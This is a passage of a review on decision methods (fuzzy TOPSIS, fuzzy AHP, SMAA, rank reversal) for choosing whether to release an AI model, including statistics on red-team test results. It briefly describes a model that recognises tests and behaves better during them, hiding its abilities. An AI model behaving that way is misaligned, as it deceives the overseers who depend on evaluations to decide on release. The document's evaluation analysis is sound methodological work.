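When the weights are ordinary numbers, the fuzzy calculation doesn't affect the ranking. The centroid of (40, 70, 85) is 65, and an analyst who entered 65 at the start would also get 56.5. The ranges are useful only if the developer looks at them before defuzzifying.

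### Fuzzy TOPSIS

*Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) follows the usual fuzzy TOPSIS procedure, in which experts rate options and criteria in words such as "good" or "very important". A conversion table turns each word into a triangular fuzzy number. The analyst then scales the option ratings, multiplies them by the fuzzy criteria weights, and calculates each option's distance to a fuzzy ideal and anti-ideal. The most common distance measure for two triangular numbers is the square root of the average squared difference between their three corresponding values.

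Fuzzy TOPSIS often differs from TOPSIS in more than its use of fuzzy numbers. The common version calculates a distance for each criterion and adds these distances, whereas TOPSIS adds their squares and then takes the square root. If all scores are single numbers, closeness in this version gives the same order as the weighted sum. In the release example, closeness is 0.58 for limited release, 0.50 for full release and 0.45 for hold, whereas TOPSIS ranks full release above limited release. With the misuse score of (40, 70, 85), limited release falls to 0.56 but still ranks first. An analyst who switched from TOPSIS to fuzzy TOPSIS might wrongly attribute the new top-ranked option to a better treatment of uncertainty rather than to the different way of adding distances.

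### Fuzzy AHP

Fuzzy AHP replaces each pairwise comparison with a triangular fuzzy number. Chan, Sun and Chung (2019) write in *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used instead of Analytic Hierarchy Process?* that van Laarhoven and Pedrycz were the first to do this, and that Buckley added a simple way to calculate the weights in 1985. Widening each of the earlier comparisons between the four release criteria by one step in both directions turns 2 into (1, 2, 3) and its reciprocal into (1/3, 1/2, 1). Buckley's method multiplies the four entries in each row, takes the fourth root, and divides each row's result by the sum of the results for all rows.

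*Applications of the extent analysis method on fuzzy AHP* (1996) describes another popular procedure. The analyst adds the entries in each row and divides by the total for the table to get a fuzzy share for each criterion. The analyst then compares each criterion with every other and finds the degree of possibility that its share is at least as large. The smallest of these degrees, after rescaling, is the criterion's weight.

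| Criterion | Plain AHP | Buckley's fuzzy weight | Centroid, rescaled | Extent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.47 | (0.24, 0.47, 0.83) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Misuse | 0.28 | (0.14, 0.28, 0.55) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 0.16 | (0.08, 0.16, 0.33) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Evidence | 0.10 | (0.06, 0.10, 0.19) | 0.10 | 0 |

Buckley's centroids are close to the plain AHP weights. Extent analysis gives evidence zero weight, although the decision-makers judged it a quarter as important as benefit. The highest plausible share for evidence is 0.18 and the lowest for benefit is 0.23, so their triangles do not overlap and the degree of possibility is zero. Limited release still ranks first with these weights, but its lead over full release shrinks to about 3 points. Extent analysis is a poor choice for a release decision because it can remove a criterion that people consider relevant.

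Buckley's ranges have a different flaw. The upper limit of 0.83 for benefit comes from dividing benefit's highest value by a sum in which every criterion, including benefit itself, has its lowest value. Krejčí (2018), in *MCDM methods based on pairwise comparison matrices and their fuzzy extension*, explains the error with a litre of beer. Someone pours between 450 and 520 ml into a glass, leaving between 480 and 550 ml in the bottle. Adding the two ranges gives 930 to 1,070 ml, but the total must be exactly a litre.

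Krejčí's remedy is constrained fuzzy arithmetic, which allows only combinations of values that can occur together. If benefit counts three times as much as misuse, misuse must count a third as much as benefit throughout the calculation. In the release example, this narrows the range for benefit's weight from 0.24–0.83 to 0.33–0.56. The remaining uncertainty still matters for the decision, since full release scores 62 points and limited release 55 at the upper end of the range.

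### The dispute over fuzzy judgements

Supporters of fuzzy ranking argue that human judgements are vague rather than random. When an executive calls misuse "moderately more important" than evidence, the phrase could stand for several numbers, and no further observation would show which one is correct. Krejčí adds that replacing such a phrase with a single number discards information and can change the ranking.

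Saaty, who invented AHP, objected to fuzzy versions of it. In *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty and Tran (2007) argue that judgements on the nine-point scale are already fuzzy, and that nobody has proved that making them fuzzier brings the result closer to the truth. They tested this on questions with known answers. About 30 people compared seven drinks by how much of each Americans consume. Plain AHP estimated water's share at 32.7% and the fuzzy version at 35.8%, while the true figure was 33%. The errors across all seven drinks totalled 4 percentage points for plain AHP and 10 for the fuzzy version. Plain AHP was also more accurate overall on the protein content of seven foods.

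In a third test, one person compared the areas of five shapes and gave very inconsistent answers. One fuzzy adjustment cut the inconsistency measure from 0.63 to 0.47 but raised the total error from 17 to 18 percentage points. Another cut the measure to 0.36 but raised the error to 24 points. Making judgements more consistent can therefore make them less accurate.

These tests don't refute the supporters' main claim. The participants had given single numbers, and Krejčí agrees that fuzzifying those without a good reason gains nothing. Unlike both methods in the table above, Saaty and Tran's procedure also searched within the ranges for a more consistent set of judgements. Three examples are also too few to settle the matter. A fairer test would ask people for their own ranges.

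In *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, Zhü (2014) argued that the popular fuzzy AHP procedures conflict with the principles of both fuzzy set theory and AHP. He also objected that fuzzy AHP has no generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers or to check whether its results are valid. Fedrizzi and Krejčí (2015), in *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'*, replied that his evidence and reasoning were far from proving a fallacy. Krejčí later acknowledged that some of the problems Zhü pointed to need fixing. Zhü's complaint about ranking seems justified in practice, because an analyst who can choose between ranking by centroids and ranking by degrees of possibility has one more way to influence the result.

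Larger studies suggest that fuzziness rarely helps. Chan and colleagues compared plain and fuzzy AHP on every sufficiently consistent table of three or four items whose entries above the diagonal were whole numbers from 1 to 9. In more than 90% of cases, some width of fuzzy number left the order of the items unchanged. The order was most likely to change when several items were about equally important. They concluded that fuzzy AHP was not preferable to plain AHP. In a software purchase by Turkish Airlines, both methods ranked four criteria in the same order. When the researchers altered one comparison so that two criteria tied under plain AHP, the fuzzy version separated them. This is a doubtful advantage, because a developer should trust the order least when items are nearly tied.

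In *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?*, Ahmed and Kılıç (2024) report numerical and empirical tests in which plain AHP generally gave significantly better results than existing fuzzy methods. They thought some possible benefits of fuzzification deserved further study.

Krejčí cites the view, held by supporters of fuzzy sets, that probability suits incomplete knowledge of the world, while fuzzy sets suit imprecision in people's thinking. In the release decision, the range of 40 to 85 for misuse mostly reflects incomplete knowledge of how well the filters will hold up, which further testing could reduce. Fuzzy numbers are therefore easier to defend for executives' verbal judgements of importance than for test results.

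### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have used these methods to choose between AI models, but rarely to make release decisions. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) treats choosing a language model for AI agents as a choice from a finite list with several objectives. It eliminates dominated models before any weighting and names TOPSIS as one way to rank the rest.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) applies weighted sums, TOPSIS and other schemes to models that turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The criteria are performance results for each task and language, and the study checks how far rankings agree across tasks. For English, it lists Qwen3-Embedding-4B and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B among the most robust models. Agreement across tasks doesn't show that the ranking is right, and the same limitation applies to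 the stability test of PROMETHEE.

According to *HugSelect* (2026), multi-criteria studies of AI and software choices typically compare small, fixed sets of options on criteria that experts chose in advance. Some studies that combine AI with fuzzy TOPSIS rank things other than AI systems. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* ranks reasons for developing AI ethically, and *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis* (2026) ranks applicants for software jobs. The second paper describes its weighting as methodologically grounded "rather than subjective or arbitrary", but someone still has to choose which triangular number represents each word, and using a formula doesn't make that choice objective.

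*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) checked a fuzzy method against known answers. Four open-weight language models judged which response was better in 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that records the correct choice. The judging model compared criteria on the nine-point scale and stated its confidence in each comparison. Higher confidence produced a narrower triangular fuzzy number.

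| Judging model and scoring scale | Direct scoring | Plain AHP | Fuzzy AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 1–5 | 71.8% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1–10 | 82.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% |

Both versions of AHP started from the same comparisons, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of fuzziness alone. For gpt-oss-20b, fuzzy AHP got six more pairs right out of 620, which could easily be chance. For the strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, direct scoring on the 1–10 scale was right 87.4% of the time and beat both versions. Still, this test is better evidence for fuzzy AHP than an unchecked ranking, and its ranges came from the judge's stated confidence, as supporters recommend. The result applies to choosing the better of two answers when a correct choice exists, whereas a developer deciding between full and limited release has no known correct weights to check its own against.

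## Decisions under uncertain evidence and undecided weights

The ranking methods take scores and weights as given, but a developer may be unsure how its model behaves, what will happen after release, and how much each criterion matters. Further testing can reduce doubt about the model's behaviour, so statistical methods apply there. For events after release, the developer can estimate the chance of each outcome and compare the options' average results, or use a cautious rule if it can't estimate those chances. Experiments can't determine what executives should value, so an analyst works out which weights would favour each option. A fuzzy number can represent any of these doubts but doesn't indicate which ones more testing would reduce.

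### No failures in 300 trials

If testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the trials are independent and the model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. Any higher rate would make the result even less likely, so statisticians give 1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence.

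For n clean trials the limit is roughly 3/n, which gives the rule of three its name. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

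The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If the failure rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A test with no failures is therefore weak reassurance against people who can try as often as the testers did. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 harmful requests would produce about 1,000 failures. That number depends on whether a failure means only a harmful answer or any reply that isn't a refusal.

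### What the rule leaves out

Test prompts are rarely independent, because testers often write many versions of one idea. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

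Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but Kaur notes that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers therefore can't use the card to calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience. Sampling each prompt only once or a few times is worse. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that this substantially underestimates the failure rate, because a model may refuse a request several times before answering it.

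A clean result gives no information about conditions that the testers did not try. Kaur compared two well-known test suites with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real messages came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the suites are unlike real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

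Weak elicitation is another gap, because testers who don't know the best techniques may fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers first try their procedure on a model known to have the ability and report how often they find it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin for weak elicitation, and that developers often don't.

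The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Running 300,000 trials instead of 300 doesn't help, because the testers still learn only how the model behaves in tests. A positive control doesn't solve this either, because the control model may not hide its abilities, and the testers would then overestimate their chance of catching a model that does.

### A limit is not a best estimate

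Even without these problems, 1% would be the wrong number to use in a decision. It is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the tests, and a developer comparing average results needs the most accurate estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how a cautious figure can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, lower than the 5.3% given by the paper's best estimate of that rate.

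A best estimate of the failure rate depends on a prior, an assumption made before testing about which rates are plausible. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the estimate after 300 trials without a failure is 0.33%. Another prior that statisticians regard as uninformative gives 0.17%. Winkler and his co-authors conclude that such priors are not really uninformative when testers have seen no failures, and that people should use priors that reflect what they actually believe. An AI developer, for example, could start from the failure rate of its previous model.

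According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, multiplying several upper limits together gives a result that is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. A developer that tests three layers of safeguards separately should therefore multiply its best estimates for each layer and then report how uncertain the product is.

### Expected utility

Since a failure rate is only a proxy for harm, suppose experts have estimated the chance, p, that a release does serious harm. If a safe release gains 10 units, a harmful one loses 1,000 and holding the model gains nothing, the expected utility of release is

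10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Release has a positive expected value only if the chance of harm is below about 1%. If a harmful release would lose 10,000 units, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

To measure utilities, an analyst asks people to compare guaranteed outcomes with gambles, as Tervonen (2007) explains in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*. Here the executives would say what chance of harm would make releasing the model exactly as good as holding it. An answer of 0.99% yields the utilities above. With only these two options, the utilities are just another way of stating the highest chance of harm the executives would accept. They become more useful when there are other options to compare.

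Kaur uses the same reasoning to decide how much testing is enough. Since a harmful release is 100 times as bad as needlessly holding a safe model, the developer should release when the odds of harm are 1 to 100 or lower. If it starts from even odds, its tests have to lower those odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would fail 1% of trials and an acceptable one 0.5%, the developer would need 915 trials without a failure. If both failure rates were ten times lower, it would need 9,204.

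### How long to wait for more tests

At a 0.5% chance of harm, release has an expected utility of 4.95. A perfect test would let the developer release the model if it was safe and hold it otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.995 × 10, or 9.95. The difference of 5 units is the value of perfect information. If each month of delay reduces utility by 1 unit, no test is worth a delay of more than five months.

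| Chance of harm | Expected utility of release | Better option without the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | Release | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | Release | 5.0 |
| 0.99% | About 0 | Tie | 9.9 |
| 2% | −10.2 | Hold | 9.8 |
| 50% | −495 | Hold | 5.0 |

Information is worth most when releasing the model and holding it are nearly tied. It is still worth a lot when the developer would otherwise hold the model, because a good result would let the developer release it and recover the benefits lost by holding.

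Real tests are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a team of attackers flags 90% of harmful models but also 10% of safe ones. If the prior chance of harm is 0.5%, a flag raises it to 4.3%, so the developer holds the model, and a clean result lowers it to 0.06%. The exercise is worth 3.5 units. If the team still flagged 90% of harmful models but also flagged 85% of safe ones, a flag would raise the chance of harm only to 0.53%. The developer would then release the model whatever the team reported, so the exercise would be worth nothing.

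A test is also worthless if the developer can't act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluators reported findings every two weeks for five months, while engineers changed the product three times. This suggests that the company lacked the capacity to make repairs rather than the information to guide them, although a policy of bundling changes would produce the same pattern. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats further work as a separate decision. In its example, managers decide whether to invest in more controls and evidence, and leave the decision to deploy for a later review.

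The effect of a month's delay can also change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development during a period of rapid progress. A month's pause reduces risk most at the start. From about month 16 it increases risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left that new safety knowledge could prevent. For models that anyone can download, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the safety value of waiting depends on whose access it delays. If criminals can soon get a substitute and defenders can't, waiting may protect nobody. Rivals also respond to one another's launches, so the best time for one developer to release depends partly on what the others do.

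### When nobody can estimate the chance of harm

Some harms have no history from which to estimate a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give loss of control over AI as an example, and warn that a single risk score can create a false sense of precision. Two well-known decision rules need no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the regret rule, they compare each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

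The table adds a limited release that gains 4 units if the model is safe and loses 5 if it is harmful, because the developer can quickly withdraw access.

| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 4 | −5 | 6 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The worst-case rule picks hold, which can't lose anything. Like the lexicographic preferences described earlier, it gives up any benefit, however large, to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm. Evidence this poor is a good reason to distrust very small probability estimates, as a supporter of the rule might argue, but not to ignore the difference between a remote possibility and a likely disaster. The rule's choice also depends on which outcomes the table includes. If holding the model could leave hospitals open to an attack that the model would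 have helped prevent, hold would have a bad worst case too.

The regret rule picks limited release because it counts the benefits lost by holding a safe model. Its weakness is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice. Suppose the developer could also hold the model and pay to strengthen other companies' defences. This gains 8 units if the model is harmful, since rivals will soon have similar models, and loses 5 if it is safe. The new option's largest regret is 15, so the rule rejects it. But limited release now falls 13 units short of the best option if the model is harmful, while the largest regret from only holding the model is still 10. The rule therefore switches from limited release to holding the model, an example of rank reversal.

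Developers usually know something about the chance of harm, however. In this table, full release has the highest expected utility if that chance is below 0.6%, limited release if it is between 0.6% and 44%, and hold above that. A developer who can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5% can rule out hold. To choose between the other two, it could compare their expected utilities at 5%, the top of the range, where limited release gets 3.55 and full release −40.5. This seems a better form of caution than either rule, because it uses what the developer knows. But the result depends on the upper end of the range, and raising that to 50% would make hold the choice again.

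A good middle option also makes testing less valuable. At a 2% chance of harm, perfect information is worth 9.8 units if the only choices are full release and hold, but about 6 if limited release is also available.

### Asking which weights favour each option

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA; Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) is used when people can't or won't agree on weights. The analyst finds out which weights would make each option the best, instead of asking for weights and calculating the best option, as is usual. A computer typically draws thousands of random sets of weights and records how each set ranks the options.

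In the release example, suppose the benefit weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the other three weights share the rest in their original proportions. The earlier calculation showed that hold wins below a benefit weight of about 0.19 and full release wins above about 0.51. Hold therefore wins in about 19% of cases, full release in about 49%, and neither in the remaining 32%.

| Option | First | Second | Last | Average benefit weight when first |
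|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 48.5% | 9.4% | 42.1% | 0.76 |
| Limited release | 33.0% | 67.0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Hold | 18.5% | 23.6% | 57.9% | 0.09 |

The percentages are rank acceptability indices. Full release ranks first most often, but it also ranks last in 42.1% of cases, while limited release never ranks last. In direct comparisons, limited release beats full release in 51.5% of cases and beats hold in 81.5%. Reporting only first places would leave out these results.

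The last column shows part of each option's central weights, which are the average of the weights under which that option wins. Executives can use them to see how they would have to weight the criteria to favour each option. Someone who favours full release should be comfortable with a benefit weight of around 0.76, which makes the benefit swing worth more than three times all the other swings combined.

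SMAA can also draw uncertain scores at random. The confidence factor is the chance that an option wins under its own central weights when the scores vary. If limited release's misuse score were equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 85, its confidence factor would be just over 80%. A low figure would mean that the developer needs better test data before it can rely on the ranking, whatever its priorities.

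SMAA is often most useful for narrowing a list. In Tervonen's study of lifts for high-rise buildings, it reduced ten systems to four realistic candidates, one of which was clearly the best compromise. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses it to rank countries by their progress in AI, again without a fixed set of weights.

### Why equal probabilities are not neutral

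The 48.5% figure depends on an assumption about weights, and there are several ways to treat all weights "equally", so it is not the chance that full release is the right choice.

| How the analyst draws the weights | Full release first | Limited release first | Hold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit weight from 0 to 1, others in proportion | 48.5% | 33.0% | 18.5% |
| All sets of four weights that add up to 1 | 12.6% | 59.9% | 27.5% |
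| Each criterion rated from 0 to 100, then rescaled | 4.3% | 78.5% | 17.2% |

Every row uses a uniform distribution, yet full release's share falls from nearly half to less than 5%. The benefit weight averages 0.5 in the first row, because the analyst singled benefit out, while all four weights average 0.25 in the other two rows. Separate ratings also produce fewer extreme weights, and full release wins only when the weight on benefit is extreme.

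Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, connect the last two rows to different assumptions about how people weight criteria. Some people may divide a fixed number of points among the criteria, while others rate each one freely. How well a formula turns a ranking of criteria into weights depends on which of these the researcher assumes, and nobody knows which one fits a company's executives.

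The number of criteria also affects the results. If the developer merges the two safety criteria into one and draws from all sets of three weights, full release's share rises from 12.6% to 25.8% and hold's falls from 27.5% to 11.4%. Tervonen warns that scaling has a similar effect. Redefining 100 on the benefit scale as twice the benefit of full release cuts full release's share in the first row from 48.5% to 32.0%. In an ordinary weighted sum, the analyst could raise the benefit weight to compensate, but a uniform distribution over weights doesn't adjust when the scale changes.

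Drawing value functions at random creates the same kind of problem. *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) examines a common procedure that draws random values, sorts them and assigns them to the options' scores. If most of the scores lie near the top of the scale, the resulting curves tend to get steeper towards the top, even though the analyst did not choose that shape.

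A developer can make SMAA more informative by asking decision-makers for some preferences. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, start from comparisons between options that the decision-makers know well. They find a set of weights that fits those comparisons and assign less probability to weights further from that set. They choose the rate of decline that makes the stated comparisons most probable. This is better than treating all weights as equally likely, but the analyst still has to assume a general shape for the decline.

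Executives can sometimes rule out an option by agreeing on a range for a weight. If they agree only that the benefit weight lies between 0.3 and 0.6, with the other weights in their original proportions, limited release beats hold throughout the range, whatever the probability of each weight. If every weight in the range is assumed equally likely, limited release ranks first in 71.6% of cases and full release in 28.4%, but those figures depend on that assumption. It would be more useful to tell the executives that the top choice changes from limited to full release at a benefit weight of 0.51, and ask whether their own weight is above or below that.

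## Rank reversal and disagreement between methods

In many MCDA methods, adding, removing or replacing one option can change the order of two others, which is called rank reversal. Executives rarely have a final list of options when they agree on scores and weights, so a release plan proposed later can change the order of the existing ones.

Many decision theorists treat rank reversal as an error because it conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Under this principle, a developer that prefers limited release to full release should still do so after a colleague suggests a third option that is worse than both.

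### Adding open-weight release

Suppose the colleague suggests open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. ("Weights" here means the model's internal numbers, not the importance of criteria.) Suppose also that users benefit as much as from full release, so the option scores 100 for benefit. On safety from misuse, it is as far below full release as full release is below hold, so it scores −100 on the existing scale. It scores 0 on the other two criteria. Full release dominates it, because the two tie on benefit and misaligned behaviour, and full release is better on misuse and evidence.

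The misuse scale is local, so its worst option must score 0. The analyst therefore rescales the misuse scores, which run from −100 to 100, to run from 0 to 100 and recalculates the totals.

| Option | Misuse, old scale | Misuse, new scale | Old total | New total, old weights | New total, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 70 | 85 | 58 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Full release | 0 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 61.5 |
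| Hold | 100 | 100 | 45 | 45 | 57.7 |
| Open-weight release | −100 | 0 | – | 45 | 34.6 |

With the old weights, full release now scores higher than limited release, although nobody has changed their mind about either. One point on the new misuse scale covers two points on the old one, but the weight is still 0.30, so preventing a given amount of misuse counts half as much as before. Limited release's advantage on misuse therefore falls from 21 points to 10.5, a loss larger than its original 8-point overall lead.

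The last column doubles the misuse weight relative to the others, to match the wider range. The misuse weight becomes 0.46 once the weights add up to 1 again, and limited release returns to first place. An analyst can easily forget this correction, because software may rescale the columns automatically when someone adds a row. It is simpler to leave the scale alone, so that open-weight release keeps its score of −100 and gets a total of 15, while the other three options keep their old totals.

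Removing dominated options before calculating anything would also have prevented this reversal, but a small change in one score would have let it happen anyway. Suppose open-weight release scored 55 for evidence, because outside researchers could study the model closely and publish what they found. No option would then dominate it, so it would stay in the analysis, and full release would again beat limited release by 65 to 62.5.

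### The dispute over AHP

The long argument about rank reversal began in 1983, when Belton and Gear published a small example against AHP. When analysts use AHP to score options as well as criteria, they usually divide each score by its column total, so that every option gets a share. The table below shows the example as Peng, Liu and colleagues reproduce it, with three equally weighted criteria. Belton and Gear added an exact copy of option B.

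| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | AHP score before | AHP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Adding a copy of B puts A ahead of B, which had ranked first. On criterion 1, where B is strong, the copy cuts B's share from 9/11 to 9/20. On criterion 2, where A is strong, A's share falls only from 9/11 to 9/12. The stated weights of the criteria are still equal, but a point on criterion 1 now adds much less to an option's total than a point on criterion 2. The ranking in the release example reversed for the same reason.

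Saaty, who invented AHP, did not accept that rank reversal was a fault. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he called it "sophistry to insist that rank should always be preserved" and gave cases in which a new option sensibly changes the order. In one, a woman prefers hat A to hat B until the shop assistant finds another hat identical to A. She then chooses B because she might meet someone wearing the same hat as hers. Saaty gave style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. At first A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. The copy makes B six times as rare as A, and B then wins by roughly 0.5 to 0.25.

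The woman's choice is reasonable, but it doesn't support dividing by column totals. Rareness is one of the criteria, and A's rareness fell, so a weighted sum on fixed scales would also rank B first given the new scores. In Belton and Gear's example, the scores of A and B don't change.

In another of Saaty's cases, a company prefers Jack to Susan because it needs his computer skills. It then hires John, who has similar skills, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. Here too, more has changed than the list of options, because John now works there. If John had only applied for a job, the company would still need Jack.

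Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, offered a test for telling the two kinds of reversal apart. If a new option changes the order by bringing information, the new order should remain even after the option is withdrawn. In his example, a diner orders steak because he doubts the cook. When he hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, he decides the cook must be skilled and orders salmon instead. He would still want the salmon if the frogs' legs ran out.

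The reversal in the release example fails this test, because limited release returns to first place when the developer deletes the open-weight row. A reversal would be justified if, for example, discussing open-weight release reminded the executives that thieves could copy the model from the company's servers, and they lowered the misuse score for full release as a result. They would have no reason to raise the score again after rejecting the open-weight plan.

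Schoner also answered the argument from scarcity with an example in which someone prefers tennis to golf and then learns about hiking, which gets the same scores as tennis for enjoyment and exercise. AHP may then rank golf first, although this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf. Hiking isn't a copy of tennis in any ordinary sense, and tennis is no less enjoyable because hiking exists.

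### Dyer's critique and later defences

The most serious objection seems to be Dyer's (1990). In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, he called AHP's rankings "arbitrary" and blamed the assumption that people can weight criteria without knowing which options they will compare. If dividing by column totals changes what a point is worth, a weight that someone chose before seeing the options has no definite meaning. Reversal is then only one sign of the problem, and a ranking that has never reversed may be just as arbitrary.

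Some defenders had complained that adding an exact copy of B was unfair. Dyer replaced it with a near copy that scored 8 instead of 9 on criteria 1 and 3. B is better than the near copy on those criteria and equal on criterion 2, but adding it still moves A ahead of B, by 0.37 to 0.30.

Peng and colleagues raised a more technical objection in 2025. The example requires people to judge one option 9/8 times as good as another, but AHP's scale has no such value. If they round the 8 up to 9, A and B are tied at first, so adding the copy breaks a tie instead of reversing an order. But when Peng and colleagues fitted the example to the scale another way, the reversal remained.

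Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argued that analysts should ignore Belton and Gear's example because scores from human comparisons are only estimates. B's lead of 0.47 to 0.45 is too small to rely on. However, measurement error doesn't explain the reversal, since both calculations use the same judgements about A and B, including any errors in them.

*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* (1995) takes a middle position, accepting that rank reversal is undesirable but denying that it invalidates the method. It recommends that analysts identify the situations that AHP suits. To apply Schoner's test to a release decision, an analyst can delete each losing option in turn and recalculate. If the winner changes without any new information, the scores need to be corrected.

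### The ideal mode and other repairs

Saaty's own fix, known as the ideal mode, divides each score by the best score in its column instead of by the column total. In Belton and Gear's example, B then scores 0.70 and A scores 0.67. Adding a copy of B changes neither score because the best score in each column stays the same.

Saaty wrote that this prevents reversal as long as nobody revises the weights, but that is true only if the new option doesn't set a new best score on any criterion. Schoner's paper has an example with two equally weighted criteria, on which A scores 1 and 3 and B scores 3 and 1, so they tie. Suppose someone adds an option that scores 5 and 0.5. The best score on the first criterion rises from 3 to 5, so B's lead over A there counts for less. In the ideal mode, A now scores 0.60, the new option 0.58 and B 0.47. An AI developer would face this problem whenever a new plan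 was the safest or most useful so far.

Belton and Gear proposed adjusting the weights each time the scale changes, much as in the last column of the open-weight table. Peng and colleagues tried to refute this by adding the same options in two different orders. The final scores of A and B were in the ratio 63 to 67 when they started with A, and 28 to 18 when they started with B. But both calculations began with equal weights while only one option was on the list, so the first treated A's scores on the three criteria as equally valuable, and the second treated B's scores that way. These are different preferences, so the two calculations should give different answers. The experiment is better evidence for Dyer's point that equal weights mean nothing until someone specifies what they make equal.

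Schoner's remedies begin with that question. In one, people compare the total value of all the options on one criterion with their total value on another, and repeat the comparison when the list of options changes. In another, they pick a single option and compare its value on one criterion with its value on the next. The second approach needs fewer new judgements, because the reference option can stay the same when others are added or removed.

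Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the problem in Belton and Gear's example. B's scores multiply to 81 and A's to 72, and dividing a whole column by any number divides both products by that number. This works only if zero on the scale means a complete absence of the thing measured. It would fail under the open-weight rescaling, which shifts the zero as well as shrinking the range. Kazibudzki's short history of the dispute mentions a counterexample that Vargas published against multiplicative AHP. It also reports that Barzilai and Golany showed that no normalisation procedure can prevent reversal, so a developer should not expect a better procedure to solve the problem.

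### Reversals in outranking methods

Fixed scales do not prevent rank reversal in PROMETHEE when it uses the "usual" preference function, which depends only on which option scores higher on each criterion. Before the open-weight proposal, the net flows were +0.10 for limited release, 0 for full release and −0.10 for hold.

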